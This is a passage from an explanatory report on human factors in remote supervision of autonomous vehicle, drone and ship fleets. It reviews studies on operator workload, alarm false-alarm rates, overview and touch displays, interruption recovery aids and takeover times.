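Operators can also have too little to do. With three shuttles, the operator with a neglect time of 600 seconds and an interaction time of 30 seconds would be busy only 14% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell note that boredom and complacency can reduce awareness when workload is low. A stopped shuttle might then go unnoticed for longer than with a busier operator, so a smaller fleet does not guarantee faster help.

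The experiment cannot show how large this effect is. The simulation ran several times faster than real time to fit hours-long missions into 30 minutes, and even the easier session had seven events that required new planning, about one every four minutes. Waits caused by lost situation awareness were longer in the harder session, which is evidence of overload. Real shifts are much longer than these sessions, at 12 hours for Aurora's remote specialists and nine hours in the examples Waymo gives.

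Boredom matters most in remote monitoring, where the operator has to spot the vehicle that needs help. In a pool like Waymo's, the software sends the request to a free operator, so a bored operator is less likely to miss a problem. The operator, who may have been doing nothing, still needs time to understand an unfamiliar street. Cummings and Mitchell call this time cognitive reorientation. They could not measure it separately, because mouse movements don't show when someone has understood a situation.

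Companies try to limit distraction during quiet periods. Waymo bans personal devices from the operations floor, Aurora restricts their use and irrelevant conversation, and Tesla says that its software detects inattentive operators. Operators can still be bored without their phones, and the companies don't report in their letters to Markey whether these measures shorten response times.

A smaller staff would be busier but have less capacity for a surge. In the invented robotaxi service, answering 200 requests a minute without a backlog takes 100 operators. On an ordinary evening with 40 requests a minute, they would be busy 20% of the time. With 30 operators, each would be busy 67% of the time, just below the 70% limit, but the next blackout would overwhelm them within minutes. One proposed remedy is adaptive automation, which gives operators more to do when it is quiet and less when it is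 busy. Another is to keep trained people on call. After the blackout, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who led the San Francisco hearing, said that Waymo needed a workforce that could grow much larger in an emergency.

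## Fleet overviews and alerts

In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, most of the drones' waiting time passed before the operator noticed that they needed help. To find vehicles that need help, an operator can scan an overview display, watch the vehicles' camera feeds, or do other work until an alert goes off.

Scanning requires constant attention. If an operator spends 2 seconds on each of 12 shuttle markers, a full round takes 24 seconds, and a shuttle that stops just after the operator checks it will wait almost that long to be checked again. Video takes longer to read, so at 5 seconds per feed, a round takes a minute. But video can reveal problems that the software has no category for. A map marker labelled "stopped" looks the same whether passengers are boarding or someone is lying in front of the wheels.

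An alert takes no attention until it sounds, but then it interrupts whatever the operator is doing. It also works only for problems that the software can detect. Many operators will need a mixture of the three. Wohleber (2019) points out in *Vigilance and Automation* that overseeing several drones differs from a standard vigilance task because the operator has to switch between subtasks, with help from automation.

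### Watching camera feeds

People don't divide their attention evenly between screens. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) uses four factors to predict where an operator will look: how much a view stands out, how likely the operator thinks it is that something will happen there, how much it matters, and how much effort it takes to look. These factors suggest that operators will look more often at a shuttle on a busy square than at one on an empty road, even if the second has broken down.

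*Attune* is a tool for identifying what attracts a particular operator's gaze. To test it, Zhou and colleagues had 12 people without gaze-annotation experience watch eight minutes of recorded video of two robots working in a kitchen, a living room or a hallway. Each robot had three camera feeds, from the ceiling, its head and its gripper. An eye tracker recorded when participants looked from one robot to the other, and participants later explained some of these shifts.

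For each activity, the researchers divided its share of the shifts towards a robot by its share of the time. If gripping filled 10% of the video but attracted 20% of the shifts, it would score 2. Precise arm and gripper movements and purposeful actions scored above 1, meaning they attracted more shifts than their duration would predict, while driving around and standing idle scored below 1.

That pattern is worrying for anyone watching a fleet on video, because a stranded vehicle is usually standing still. However, the participants had no particular faults to find, and an idle robot in a kitchen gave them little reason to worry. Zhou and colleagues measured where people looked, not whether they noticed a problem or acted on it. They also asked participants to talk to the robots to stay engaged, and this may have changed where participants looked.

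Most participants concentrated on a few of the six feeds, though not always the same ones. Agreement about which actions drew attention, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.24 across the whole group and between 0.54 and 0.70 among people who watched the same scenario. This suggests that what drew attention depended partly on the scene. Participants' own explanations are weaker evidence, because several weren't sure whether they were remembering their reasons or making them up.

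### Adding an overview display

An overview display should save the operator from having to combine separate views of the fleet. In a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Single operator control of multiple uninhabited air vehicles situational awareness requirement*, Sebalj (2008) tested whether such a display was worth the extra attention. Participants supervised four simulated drones and decided which to send to targets on the ground, with and without an additional display that showed the drones' geographic locations and their positions relative to one another.

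With the display, participants were more accurate in choosing the drone nearest to a target that needed another look. They were no faster at reassigning drones, although Sebalj had expected them to be. Reading another screen may have taken up the time they saved on estimating distances.

Sending the right drone is part of a good intervention, so this is better evidence than a higher awareness score alone. Participants chose correctly more often and took just as long, which is an improvement at least when the targets are standing still, as they were here. But the display showed distances more or less directly, and the question participants did better on was about distance. The experiment doesn't show that an overview helps an operator find a drone that is in trouble, or choose well when the nearest drone has a low battery. With only four drones, it also provides little evidence about how a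 map works with dozens of markers.

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested larger fleets. The operator wears a mixed reality headset, which adds computer graphics to the wearer's view of the room, and sees a miniature three-dimensional city with the drones flying in it, beside a flat map and a board listing each drone's state and alerts. Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, used the system to inspect simulated buildings with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The drones flew themselves, but the pilots had to respond to problems such as lost GPS signals and could change the routes. Each seven-minute session froze three times for SAGAT questions. After each session, the pilots rated their workload on the Bedford scale, where a higher number means less spare mental capacity.

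| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (SAGAT) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (SAGAT) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (Bedford, 1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered by the fleet | 198 | 382 | about 480 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise 5 to 10 drones while staying aware of the situation. The upper figure seems optimistic, because nearly all of the drop in awareness of drone status came between 5 and 10 drones. Each drone still covered almost as many points in a fleet of 10 as in a fleet of 5. Awareness could fall by a quarter without much effect on output because the drones could inspect buildings without the pilot knowing much about the drones' status.

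The bigger drop in output, at 15 drones, may not be a sign of overload either, because that fleet had covered about 90% of the buildings' 532 inspection points and was running out of work. Output also doesn't measure how quickly or how well the pilots handled a lost GPS signal, which is where an overview should matter most. Scores fell as the fleet grew and pilots had more faults to deal with at the same time, but with six pilots and no other interface for comparison, the study can't show whether the miniature city worked better than an ordinary screen.

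The interviews are more informative about how overviews and alerts work together. Pilots mostly used the miniature city to follow progress and the status board to respond to alerts. One pilot changed routes to finish the smaller buildings first when he had fewer drones, but with a large fleet, he said, "my priority is to keep everyone safe". Another kept going through a mental checklist of coverage, finished surfaces, warning sounds and batteries. At 15 drones, several pilots had lost track of the details, and much of their work was waiting for exceptions.

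### Organising the information better

Adding another panel may not be the best first step when a larger fleet gives the operator too much to read. *Effect of Interface Design on Cognitive Workload in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Zhang, 2017) compared three versions of a drone control interface at North Carolina State University. Features were easier to find and understand in the "enhanced" version than in the baseline, and harder in the "degraded" version. Zhang checked this ranking beforehand with a usability review and a tool that scores aspects of the interface such as menu structure.

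Forty-eight participants each performed basic control tasks with one of the three versions, chosen at random. Zhang varied the drone's speed to change the pace of the work. Workload measures included NASA-TLX, heart rate and blink duration. Participants also answered questions about the system's changing state.

Workload was lowest with the enhanced interface and stayed manageable when the tasks became more demanding. This is useful for fleets, where an operator may have a quiet hour and then receive five requests at once. It also suggests that a company with a confusing control screen should fix it before adding a second one. Each version of the interface combined several changes, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

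The evidence on participants' knowledge is less direct. Zhang found that blink duration differed between the interfaces and was correlated with how well participants knew the state of the system, but this correlation doesn't establish that the enhanced interface made them better informed. Zhang also tested how participants controlled a drone rather than how they chose which of several drones needed help, so the lower workload doesn't show that interventions would improve.

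*FleetScape* has practical examples of the same approach. In early versions, selecting a drone made the miniature city turn, zoom in and follow it automatically. This got pilots to the drone faster, but they complained that they lost sight of the mission, so Xu and colleagues replaced it with a gentler zoom. One pilot switched off the layer of scanned points to reduce clutter. Others wanted to group drones by building, so that they could follow five groups instead of 15 machines. None of these changes gives the operator more information. Xu and colleagues haven't tested whether grouping leads to better decisions.

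### Why most alarms can be false

Alerts look like the obvious way to spare operators from scanning. But when real problems are rare, even an accurate alarm will usually be false. Suppose that software checks each shuttle once a minute and that 1 check in 1,000 finds a shuttle that really needs help. The alarm goes off for 95% of these real problems, and for 2% of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 100,000 checks, this gives:

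| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle needs help | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Shuttle is fine | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, about 4.5%, are genuine. The base rate, or the share of cases that need action, is so low here that false alarms from 2% of the healthy checks far outnumber genuine alarms from 95% of the real problems.

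An operator with 20 shuttles would get about 24 false alarms an hour and roughly one genuine alarm. At 15 seconds each, the false alarms would take up six minutes of the hour, which the operator can probably spare. The greater danger is that after a few shifts the operator will assume the next alarm is false.

Making the alarm more sensitive hardly helps. Even if it caught every real problem, only 4.8% of alarms would be genuine. Cutting false alarms from 2% of healthy checks to 0.1% would raise the figure to 49%. The system could reduce false alarms by sounding the alarm only if a second check also finds a problem. If errors in the two checks were independent, about 69% of alarms would be genuine, but the share of real problems missed would rise from 5% to about 10%. Alarms would also come a minute later. Real errors are rarely independent, though, because a shadow that the software mistakes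 for a person will often still be there a minute later.

The base rate can also change quickly. In a blackout, 1 check in 10 might find a shuttle that needs help, and the same alarm would be right 84% of the time. An operator who had learned to ignore the alarm on quiet days would also ignore it during the blackout, when it was most useful.

Requests from the vehicles have a similar problem. Waymo says most of them come from cars that turn out not to need an answer, although an early request may still be useful for the few that do.

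### False alarms and missed problems

Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before an alarm sounds, but the system will then miss more real problems. These two kinds of error affect operators differently. Researchers call how readily an operator responds to an alarm "compliance", and how far an operator trusts that no alarm means no problem, and so attends to other work, "reliance". On Joachim Meyer's account, false alarms should reduce compliance and missed problems should reduce reliance.

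Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, compared four alarm conditions with 39 student pilots. Each pilot flew one simulated drone to a series of targets, looked for small, camouflaged targets on the way, and monitored gauges for ten system failures. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the fourth group's gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The pilots knew which kind of mistake to expect, but not how often it would happen.

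| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Viewing time spent on the gauges when not busy | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Camouflaged targets detected when not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

The column headings describe the alarms' errors, and most alerts in the third group were genuine. But when pilots in that group were busy inspecting a target, they detected fewer than half of the failures, compared with 92% for pilots with no alarm. When the pilots weren't busy, every group detected every failure, and all three alarms made responses faster. A demonstration in a quiet control room could therefore fail to reveal that an alarm is bad.

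The eye tracking helps explain the delays. After an alert, busy pilots took 4.5 seconds to look at the gauges if their alarm was perfect, and 16 seconds if it was prone to false alarms. Those with the false-alarm-prone system then spent about 7 seconds longer checking whether the alert was real. Pilots whose alarm tended to miss failures took 4 seconds to look, about the same as those with a perfect alarm. But they spent more time on the gauges than pilots who had no alarm, because they couldn't rely on theirs to report every failure.

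They also found fewer camouflaged targets, though the difference between groups was only marginally significant. With about ten pilots in each group and ten failures per pilot, the percentages are rough. When pilots were busy, the difference between the two faulty alarms was clearer, both in failures detected and in response time.

The theory oversimplified the effects of false alarms. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. This wasn't a drone task, but it exposed participants to far more alarm errors. In 80 trials with 40 real failures, one alarm detected every failure but also gave 32 false alarms, while another gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures.

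People whose alarm often went off falsely were worse at telling failures from normal trials than people whose alarm missed failures or people with no alarm. They were also worse at the joystick task than people with a perfect alarm, even while their own alarm was silent. The frequent false alarms had made them distrust it even when it was silent, although it had never missed a failure.

Dixon and colleagues also found that one group wrongly reported a failure after 35% of false alarms. In a fleet, that would mean stopping or rerouting vehicles that were running normally. The other group, whose alarm missed some failures, found 95% of those failures but also reported a failure in 18% of the trials where nothing was wrong and the alarm stayed silent.

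Earlier drone experiments by Dixon and Wickens had pointed in the same direction, and Dixon and colleagues say that Levinthal and Wickens found similar effects in 2005 when people supervised several drones. These results don't mean that a company should prefer missed problems, because an operator can dismiss a false alarm in seconds, whereas a shuttle whose problem triggers no alert may go without help until a passenger calls. How much harm each kind of error does depends on what the operator is doing at the time and on what happens to a vehicle that gets no help.

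The experiments probably understate how much false alarms would matter in a real fleet. In the 2006 study, half of the trials contained a failure, and 40 of the 72 alarms (56%) were genuine. The shuttle alarm with a base rate of 1 in 1,000 was right only 4.5% of the time. If people grow slow and suspicious when most alarms are genuine, they are unlikely to respond well when about 95% are false.

### Alerts by sound and touch

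An alert also has to reach an operator who is looking elsewhere. An operator studying one shuttle's video can easily miss a flashing marker for another, but can notice a sound or vibration without looking at the alert. According to Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, two tasks interfere less when they use different senses. The student pilots who weren't busy responded to a failure in 2.2 seconds with a perfect audible alarm, compared with 7.2 seconds when they had to spot it on the gauges.

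In a control room, audio alerts may compete with conversations with passengers or a colleague's alerts, but operators' sense of touch is usually unoccupied. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, cite one meta-analysis in which adding touch signals improved performance most when workload was high, and another in which touch worked better than visual signals for telling drivers to take over during visually demanding tasks. These findings concern getting someone's attention, which is simpler than explaining a problem.

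Wang and colleagues tested a vest with 40 small vibrating motors on 18 students and staff at Cranfield University. Participants monitored a simulated self-driving car or drone. After about ten seconds, a sound announced a hazard, and up to three other vehicles closed in from different directions. The vest vibrated on the side each vehicle was coming from. For drones, vibrations on the upper chest or the abdomen also showed whether the other drone was above or below. Each participant did the task with only the screens, with only the vest, and with both.

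Participants rated their awareness with SART. In the drone task, the average score was 16.0 with screens only and 21.5 with the vest, whether or not participants also had screens. With the car, the vest alone raised the score less, from 21.3 to 23.7. NASA-TLX workload scores didn't differ significantly between the three arrangements.

SART scores were higher with the vest alone than with three large monitors, probably because the vest made the task feel simpler, which is enough to raise a score. About 60% of the vest's gain in the drone task came from lower ratings of demand, as calculated from the published averages. With the screens off, participants also couldn't see what the vest had left out. They rated their understanding significantly higher than with screens alone only when they had both the vest and the screens, which is stronger evidence for touch.

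The finding on workload is also weaker than it sounds. Wang and colleagues calculated that the study had only a 39% chance of detecting a difference between the arrangements as large as the one it observed. Average workload in the drone task was slightly higher with the vest and screens than with the screens alone, at 5.8 compared with 5.4. The study found no evidence that adding the vest increases workload, but it can't rule out a modest increase.

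Participants told the experimenter how many hazards there were, where they came from and in what order, but the analysis used the questionnaires rather than the accuracy of these reports. Participants had unlimited time to answer and never had to stop or steer anything. Every hazard began with a sound, so the experiment didn't test whether vibration helps people notice that something is wrong. Each trial contained only one brief series of hazards, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to the vest after six quiet hours.

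A fleet would also need a different vibration code. Each participant monitored one vehicle at a time, and a buzz on the left shoulder meant that something was approaching from that direction. An operator of 12 shuttles first needs to know which shuttle is in trouble, and if the vest used body position to show that, it could not use the same position to show where the hazard was. Even with a single vehicle, Wang and colleagues found in pilot tests that sweeping vibrations confused people when several hazards arrived together, so they switched to simple one-second pulses. For a fleet, it is probably best to use a pulse or sound only to make the operator look immediately, and to use the map to show where.

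## Understanding one vehicle's situation before taking over

An alert identifies the shuttle that needs attention, but the operator still has to work out what to do, and a live camera view may not be enough to decide. For example, the view might show shuttle 7 stopped behind a delivery van on a narrow street, but not how long the van has been there. If the van's driver walked off with a parcel ten seconds ago, the shuttle should probably wait, but if the van has been there for fifteen minutes, the shuttle should take another street.

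To choose between waiting and a detour, the operator has to find out five things:

- The vehicle's place. A street sign in the picture may give it away, but a map is quicker. A map can also show which way the shuttle is facing and whether shuttle 8 is about to turn into the same street.
- Its recent past. The operator needs to know how long the shuttle has been there and whether it has already tried to get past the van.
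- The hazard. The picture may show what is in the way, or it may show an open road, because the software has misread something harmless.
- The available actions. The picture shows whether there is room to pass, but not whether the shuttle's software will accept a command to cross the centre line.
- The time left. A rear camera may show a bus coming up behind, but it can't show a countdown in the software, after which the shuttle will act without an answer.

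Live video helps with four of these but is rarely enough on its own for any of them. It doesn't show what happened before the operator opened the view. A queue of cars behind the shuttle suggests a long wait, but the operator needs a recording or a log to know how long the van has been there.

When a vehicle has stopped for the wrong reason, an operator who sees only the camera video may also search it for a hazard that isn't there. Mutzenich and colleagues note in their review that software might obey signs meant for a parallel road or classify a dog-shaped novelty trailer as an animal. Of the 110 times Waymo's test cars in California handed control to a human in 2019, 61 involved perception problems.

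*Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, a concept paper, proposes a display that opens automatically when an alarm sounds and quickly brings the operator of several ships up to date. This could save the seconds that operators spend looking for the right screen. The benefit would depend on what the designer puts on the display, and therefore on what operators can already see for themselves.

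### What viewers notice in driving videos

For *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) filmed a 32-minute drive around Egham in southern England and cut it into eight videos, two each of motorways, main roads, country roads and residential streets. Ten people with UK driving licences watched the videos on their own computers, without sound, and imagined that they were driving. After each video, they said aloud what was happening and what they thought would happen next.

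The researchers split the answers, which totalled more than 8,000 words, into single items, such as a bend or the colour of a van. They then grouped the items into themes they had not chosen in advance, producing a taxonomy of what people notice in a road scene on video.

| Question | Theme | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening? | The road and its surroundings | 30% |
| | Manoeuvres by the driver and others | 23% |
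| | The driver's own position, speed and decisions | 21% |
| | Other vehicles | 21% |
| | Pedestrians and other road users | 5% |
| | Precautions against hazards | 1% |
| What will happen next? | The driver's next actions | 43% |
| | Other road users' next actions | 25% |
| | Possible hazards | 19% |
| | Changes in the road ahead | 13% |

A designer shouldn't read these shares as a ranking of what matters. Pedestrians make up only 5% because few of the videos contained any, but every participant mentioned them when they appeared. The instructions also influenced the answers. In a trial run, ten other people hadn't known what to say, so the researchers played participants in the main study a sample answer. It mentioned houses, trees, two red cars, a signpost, a cyclist and a speed of 30 miles an hour, and participants then reported the same kinds of details.

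Their mistakes are more useful to a designer. Some participants misjudged the car's speed, including one who thought it was going "a lot faster than 30 mile per hour". The lack of sound may have made speed harder to judge. Another said he had indicated before passing a parked vehicle. The video couldn't show this, and the participant seems to have assumed it because drivers normally indicate. One participant remembered a roundabout that wasn't there, and another saw an ambulance and expected an accident further on, but none appeared.

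A remote operator could make the same errors with a real vehicle. One participant judged that there was time to get through a green light, and Mutzenich and colleagues point out that an operator in control might have accelerated as a result. A screen can show the vehicle's speed and whether its indicators are on, since the vehicle already has this data. But viewers readily described the type and layout of the road from the picture, so a text panel repeating these details would mostly give operators more to read.

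The taxonomy also suggests leaving out some details about other traffic. Descriptions such as make, model and colour made up 55% of what participants mentioned about other vehicles, compared with 12% for location and 11% for direction of travel. A vehicle's colour, for example, might matter only for identifying it in a crash report afterwards. Mutzenich and colleagues suggest that location and direction may be more important, and that researchers should work out which details are indispensable.

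A company can't assume that all its operators will notice the same things. In one study, one participant reported 90% less than another. Some of that gap may come from how talkative they were, but a few people never mentioned an abandoned refuse truck at the side of the road, which was one of the most noticeable things in its video. Participants were also consistent across videos, so someone who mentioned speed limits once tended to keep mentioning them. These differences are a reason to mark important objects on the screen or give operators a short checklist, though the study tested neither.

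Participants' remarks that there was nothing to worry about, such as that the road was clear, made up 15% of the items about possible hazards. For an operator whose job is to confirm that a shuttle can go, that the road is clear is the most important observation. It is risky to make if part of the street is outside the cameras' view, so a screen that asks for this confirmation should mark the blind spots.

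Adding a rear camera view made no clear difference to participants' descriptions of the scene. Each participant saw the view in the top left corner of half the videos. One said afterwards that it had helped him remember more, while another thought she had hardly looked at it. However, participants only had to describe the scene, and an operator about to reverse a shuttle would have much more use for a rear camera.

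The participants had an easier task than an operator who connects to a vehicle after it has stopped, because they had watched each scene develop. They also didn't have to choose a command, and the drive passed no roadworks, which are a common reason for automated vehicles to need help. The study is therefore useful for choosing what to test on a screen, but it provides no evidence that any particular screen leads to better interventions.

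### Replaying what happened or listing the changes

Most research on showing people what they missed concerns those who return to a screen after an interruption. Like an operator who opens a shuttle's camera view for the first time, they haven't seen what led to the current situation. A replay shows them the missed period, usually at high speed, but they have to spot what matters themselves. A change list, which names the important events, is quicker to read, but someone has to choose those events beforehand.

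St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005), in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, compared the two in a simulation of naval air defence. Thirty-five people watched about 50 aircraft on a map and reported significant changes, such as an aircraft turning towards their ship or suddenly descending. Five times in each 15-minute session, the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft flew on.

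Each participant had one of five displays. The simplest was a map of the current situation. The second added a button that replayed everything since the start of the last interruption at 20 times normal speed. The third had the same replay, with red triangles on aircraft that had changed. The fourth showed the triangles on the live map, without a replay. The fifth had a change list called CHEX, which gave the time, the aircraft's number and a short description of each change. Clicking a line highlighted the aircraft on the map.

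Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006), in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tried to combine the advantages of both. They built two versions of a timeline with a bookmark for each event. Clicking on a bookmark showed the map as it had been at that moment, and one version could also play the events in between at about ten times normal speed. Nine students each supervised four simulated drones for 35 minutes, with one of the two timelines or none. Six times, the students went to the next room for about two minutes to look up places on a map.

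The largest of the drone experiments, in Sasangohar's (2009) thesis *Improving Interruption Recovery in Human-Supervisory Control (HSC)*, had 24 people play a mission commander whose team of drone operators was protecting a convoy. The timeline covered the past ten minutes and the next five, and had only four rows: attacks on the convoy, lost drones, strikes that would come too late, and changes in communication links. Every participant did one session with the timeline and one without, and had a written log of messages in both. Each session had two interruptions of two minutes.

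*Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks* (Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings, 2014) also reports that a timeline made recovery faster and more accurate. The two publications probably describe the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

The change list was much the fastest display in the air defence simulation. These are the average times that people took to report a change, leaving out the interruptions themselves:

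| Display | Changes while watching | Changes during an interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Current map only | 17 s | 23 s |
| Map with plain replay | 22 s | 32 s |
| Map with change list | 1 s | 10 s |

The plain replay was slower than no aid, and the figures understate this disadvantage because they cover only the changes that people reported correctly. Participants with the plain replay reported only half of the changes. Watching it also took time. The replay ran at 20 times normal speed, so a two-minute interruption took six seconds to watch. But it always started from the beginning of the last interruption, so it took 15 seconds if someone pressed the button three minutes after coming back.

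Scott and colleagues found no significant difference in recovery time between their three groups. People with a timeline tended to recover faster when the decision was complex and more slowly when it was simple, but there were too few participants to be confident in this pattern. The four-row timeline had a much larger effect. In Sasangohar's study, it cut the average time commanders took to resume their main task after an interruption from 28.0 seconds to 9.8 seconds. Participants with and without military training took about the same time.

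The change list also led to the fewest errors in the air defence simulation, and nobody who had it missed a change. People with red triangles on the live map missed few changes but made the most errors. They could see that an aircraft had changed but often had to guess how. A fleet map with a marker labelled only "problem" could leave operators guessing in the same way.

In the drone experiments, accuracy meant choosing the right action, which is closer to a real intervention. One decision given to the nine students shows why earlier events matter. A dangerous area had appeared on a drone's route, and the student could send the drone round either side. The area had been moving south during the interruption, so the northern route was better. A map of the current situation showed where the area was, but not that it was moving.

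Students with a timeline detected 90% of events, compared with 75% for those without, but they did not make better complex decisions. Scott and colleagues call the improvement in simple decisions significant, but its p-value was 0.102, just above their own lenient threshold of 0.1. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the timeline had no effect. Sasangohar found that decisions were significantly more accurate with the timeline in both simple and complex situations. Of the three experiments, his gives the best evidence that such an aid improves intervention quality as well as speed.

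None of the experiments asked people to choose between a replay and a change list, so it is harder to judge which they prefer. Participants with the plain replay used it 31 to 34 times per session, or about once every 30 seconds, and those with the marked replay used theirs 40 to 46 times. Neither group used it less as the experiment went on. St. John and colleagues interpret this continued use as misplaced faith in a realistic display, but these participants had no better aid, and nobody showed them how slow they were.

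The students with timelines liked being able to select particular events, but several found the timeline cluttered and wanted fewer bookmarks. They relied mainly on the bookmarks for threats and targets, which were directly relevant to their mission. All 24 of Sasangohar's participants used his simpler timeline. Half said they used it only after interruptions, while the others used it to keep up with the mission in general. However, the timeline was on a separate screen, which drew commanders away from their main task, so he redesigned it as part of the map.

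Participants also gave lower NASA-TLX workload ratings with the change list or the live triangles than with the other three displays. In this study at least, showing more information reduced workload because it saved participants from having to search.

One reason to be careful about applying these results to a street is that the tasks suited the aids. St. John and colleagues were testing their own firm's tool, and the task was to report the changes that the tool listed. Nobody using the list missed a change, so the software must have caught them all. Sasangohar's timeline likewise tracked events that a commander had to act on. With shuttle 7, the important event might be a van driver walking away with a parcel, which no designer thought to include. Operators who trust an incomplete list may stop looking for anything else.

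The other is that the poor result for replay comes from a map with 50 aircraft, where a viewer could easily be looking at the wrong one. A recording of one street has far less to search, and it might show the van driver leaving. None of these experiments tested a clip of a single vehicle's last half-minute. A short list of events in which each line opens the video at that moment would be worth testing. The operator would then need to watch only when the list doesn't explain the stop.

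### Taking over one of several vessels

After an interruption, people return to a task they already know. A takeover can come after a long quiet period, with several vehicles on the screen and a deadline for avoiding harm. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, simulated this with 32 participants, some of them ship navigators and others video gamers. They varied five things:

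| Factor | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Navigators or gamers | Neither group did better overall |
| Monitoring before the event | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, with minor effects on performance |
| Number of vessels | 1 or 3 | Worse performance with 3 |
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse performance with 20 |
| Decision support system | Available or not | Worse performance without it |

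Every participant intervened twice. The first time, the automation detected a critical event and handed over control. The second time, the participant had to detect the event and take control. Veitch and colleagues call only the second case a "takeover", although the operator has to move from watching to deciding in both cases.

Performance was worse with three vessels than with one, which is a warning against assigning many vehicles to each operator. Experienced operators in Porat and colleagues' study could supervise 15 drones, but the difference is that participants in the vessel study had to intervene under time pressure. A company that bases staffing on uneventful monitoring may overestimate how many vehicles an operator can rescue.

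The benefit of decision support is encouraging because the researchers scored participants' actions as well as their knowledge. The result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from better understanding of the situation and how much from help with the choice. A designer would need to test these separately before deciding what to put on the screen.

The findings about people are less certain. Five factors with two conditions each make 32 combinations, and the design allows only one participant for each, so a comparison between navigators and gamers has about 16 people per group. The study could have missed a modest advantage for either group. Thirty minutes of monitoring is also short compared with a nine- or twelve-hour shift. The handover always came first, so practice could have made the second intervention easier, which makes the two hard to compare.

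Time pressure probably gets worse as more vehicles need help, and having more vehicles is probably harder to manage when time is short. Suppose a shuttle operator needs 3 seconds to open the right view, 14 to understand the situation, 5 to choose an action and 3 to send the command. The total of 25 seconds is too long for a 20-second limit but well within a 60-second one. If three shuttles need help at once, the operator finishes with them after 25, 50 and 75 seconds, so the third misses even the 60-second limit.

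A display that cut the time needed to understand the situation from 14 seconds to 8 would reduce the total per shuttle to 19 seconds. The operator would then finish the three shuttles after 19, 38 and 57 seconds, all within the 60-second limit. With a single shuttle, the operator would meet the limit with or without the six-second saving. An experiment in which only one vehicle needs help can therefore miss much of a display's value.

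### Why drivers' takeover times do not transfer

Far more research covers drivers taking back control of the car they are sitting in than remote operators taking over a vehicle. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on driver takeovers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They cite a meta-analysis in which drivers took 2.72 seconds on average, which is almost certainly too little time for a remote operator.

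The two tasks start and finish at different points. Liang and colleagues measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input, which generally means turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. This measure does not capture whether the manoeuvre that follows is good. A fleet operator's response time, as defined earlier, ends only with an effective command. It also includes identifying which vehicle is in trouble and opening its view, which a driver does not have to do.

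Remote drivers also get less information than a driver in the seat. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration into the Needs and Requirements of the Remote Driver*, interviewed six people who had driven a self-driving truck of up to 40 tonnes from a workstation in the north-east of England. The workstation had three screens covering about 180 degrees and a seat that didn't move. The drivers found their view slightly limited and missed the physical feedback. Video delay can slow a remote operator further.

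The remote drivers interviewed also said they would want to keep watching the road while the truck drove itself. They would then know what had just happened, but only because they had a single truck to watch. An operator with 12 shuttles can't follow every street. The interviews recorded what remote drivers want, but didn't measure how fast or how well they took over.

Copying the vehicle's equipment doesn't remove these limits. In *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, six participants monitored and controlled simulated cargo ships from a prototype based on a full ship's bridge system. The operators' perceptual limitations were still among the main problems, even though the researchers assumed the technical components were reliable.

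In most takeovers inside a car, the vehicle is still moving and the driver may have only seconds before a collision. The truck in England stopped first, which gave its remote driver time to understand the scene. A remote operator with a moving vessel and a 20-second limit is under pressure closer to that of a driver in a car, but has less information than the driver does.

Even results from drivers don't transfer reliably to other drivers. Average takeover times in the meta-analysis ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, while 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers, averaged 1.14 seconds. In one simulator experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Heavy traffic will probably slow a remote operator too, but we can't estimate by how much from these figures.

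The overall pattern of response times is more likely to carry over. Most drivers respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer, so a time limit based on the average leaves the slow ones without enough time. If the limit is very long, drivers may treat the early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose adapting the limit to the situation by adding a buffer to the predicted takeover time.

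Someone first has to establish what the predicted time should be for remote operators. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues used expert knowledge to estimate it for ocean-going ships. A shuttle company could instead time its own operators in a simulator, with several shuttles requesting help at once, and base the time budget on the slower responses. If operators took 19 seconds on average to help a shuttle, many shuttles would still not get an answer within a 20-second limit.

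## Displays that explain the automation's reasoning

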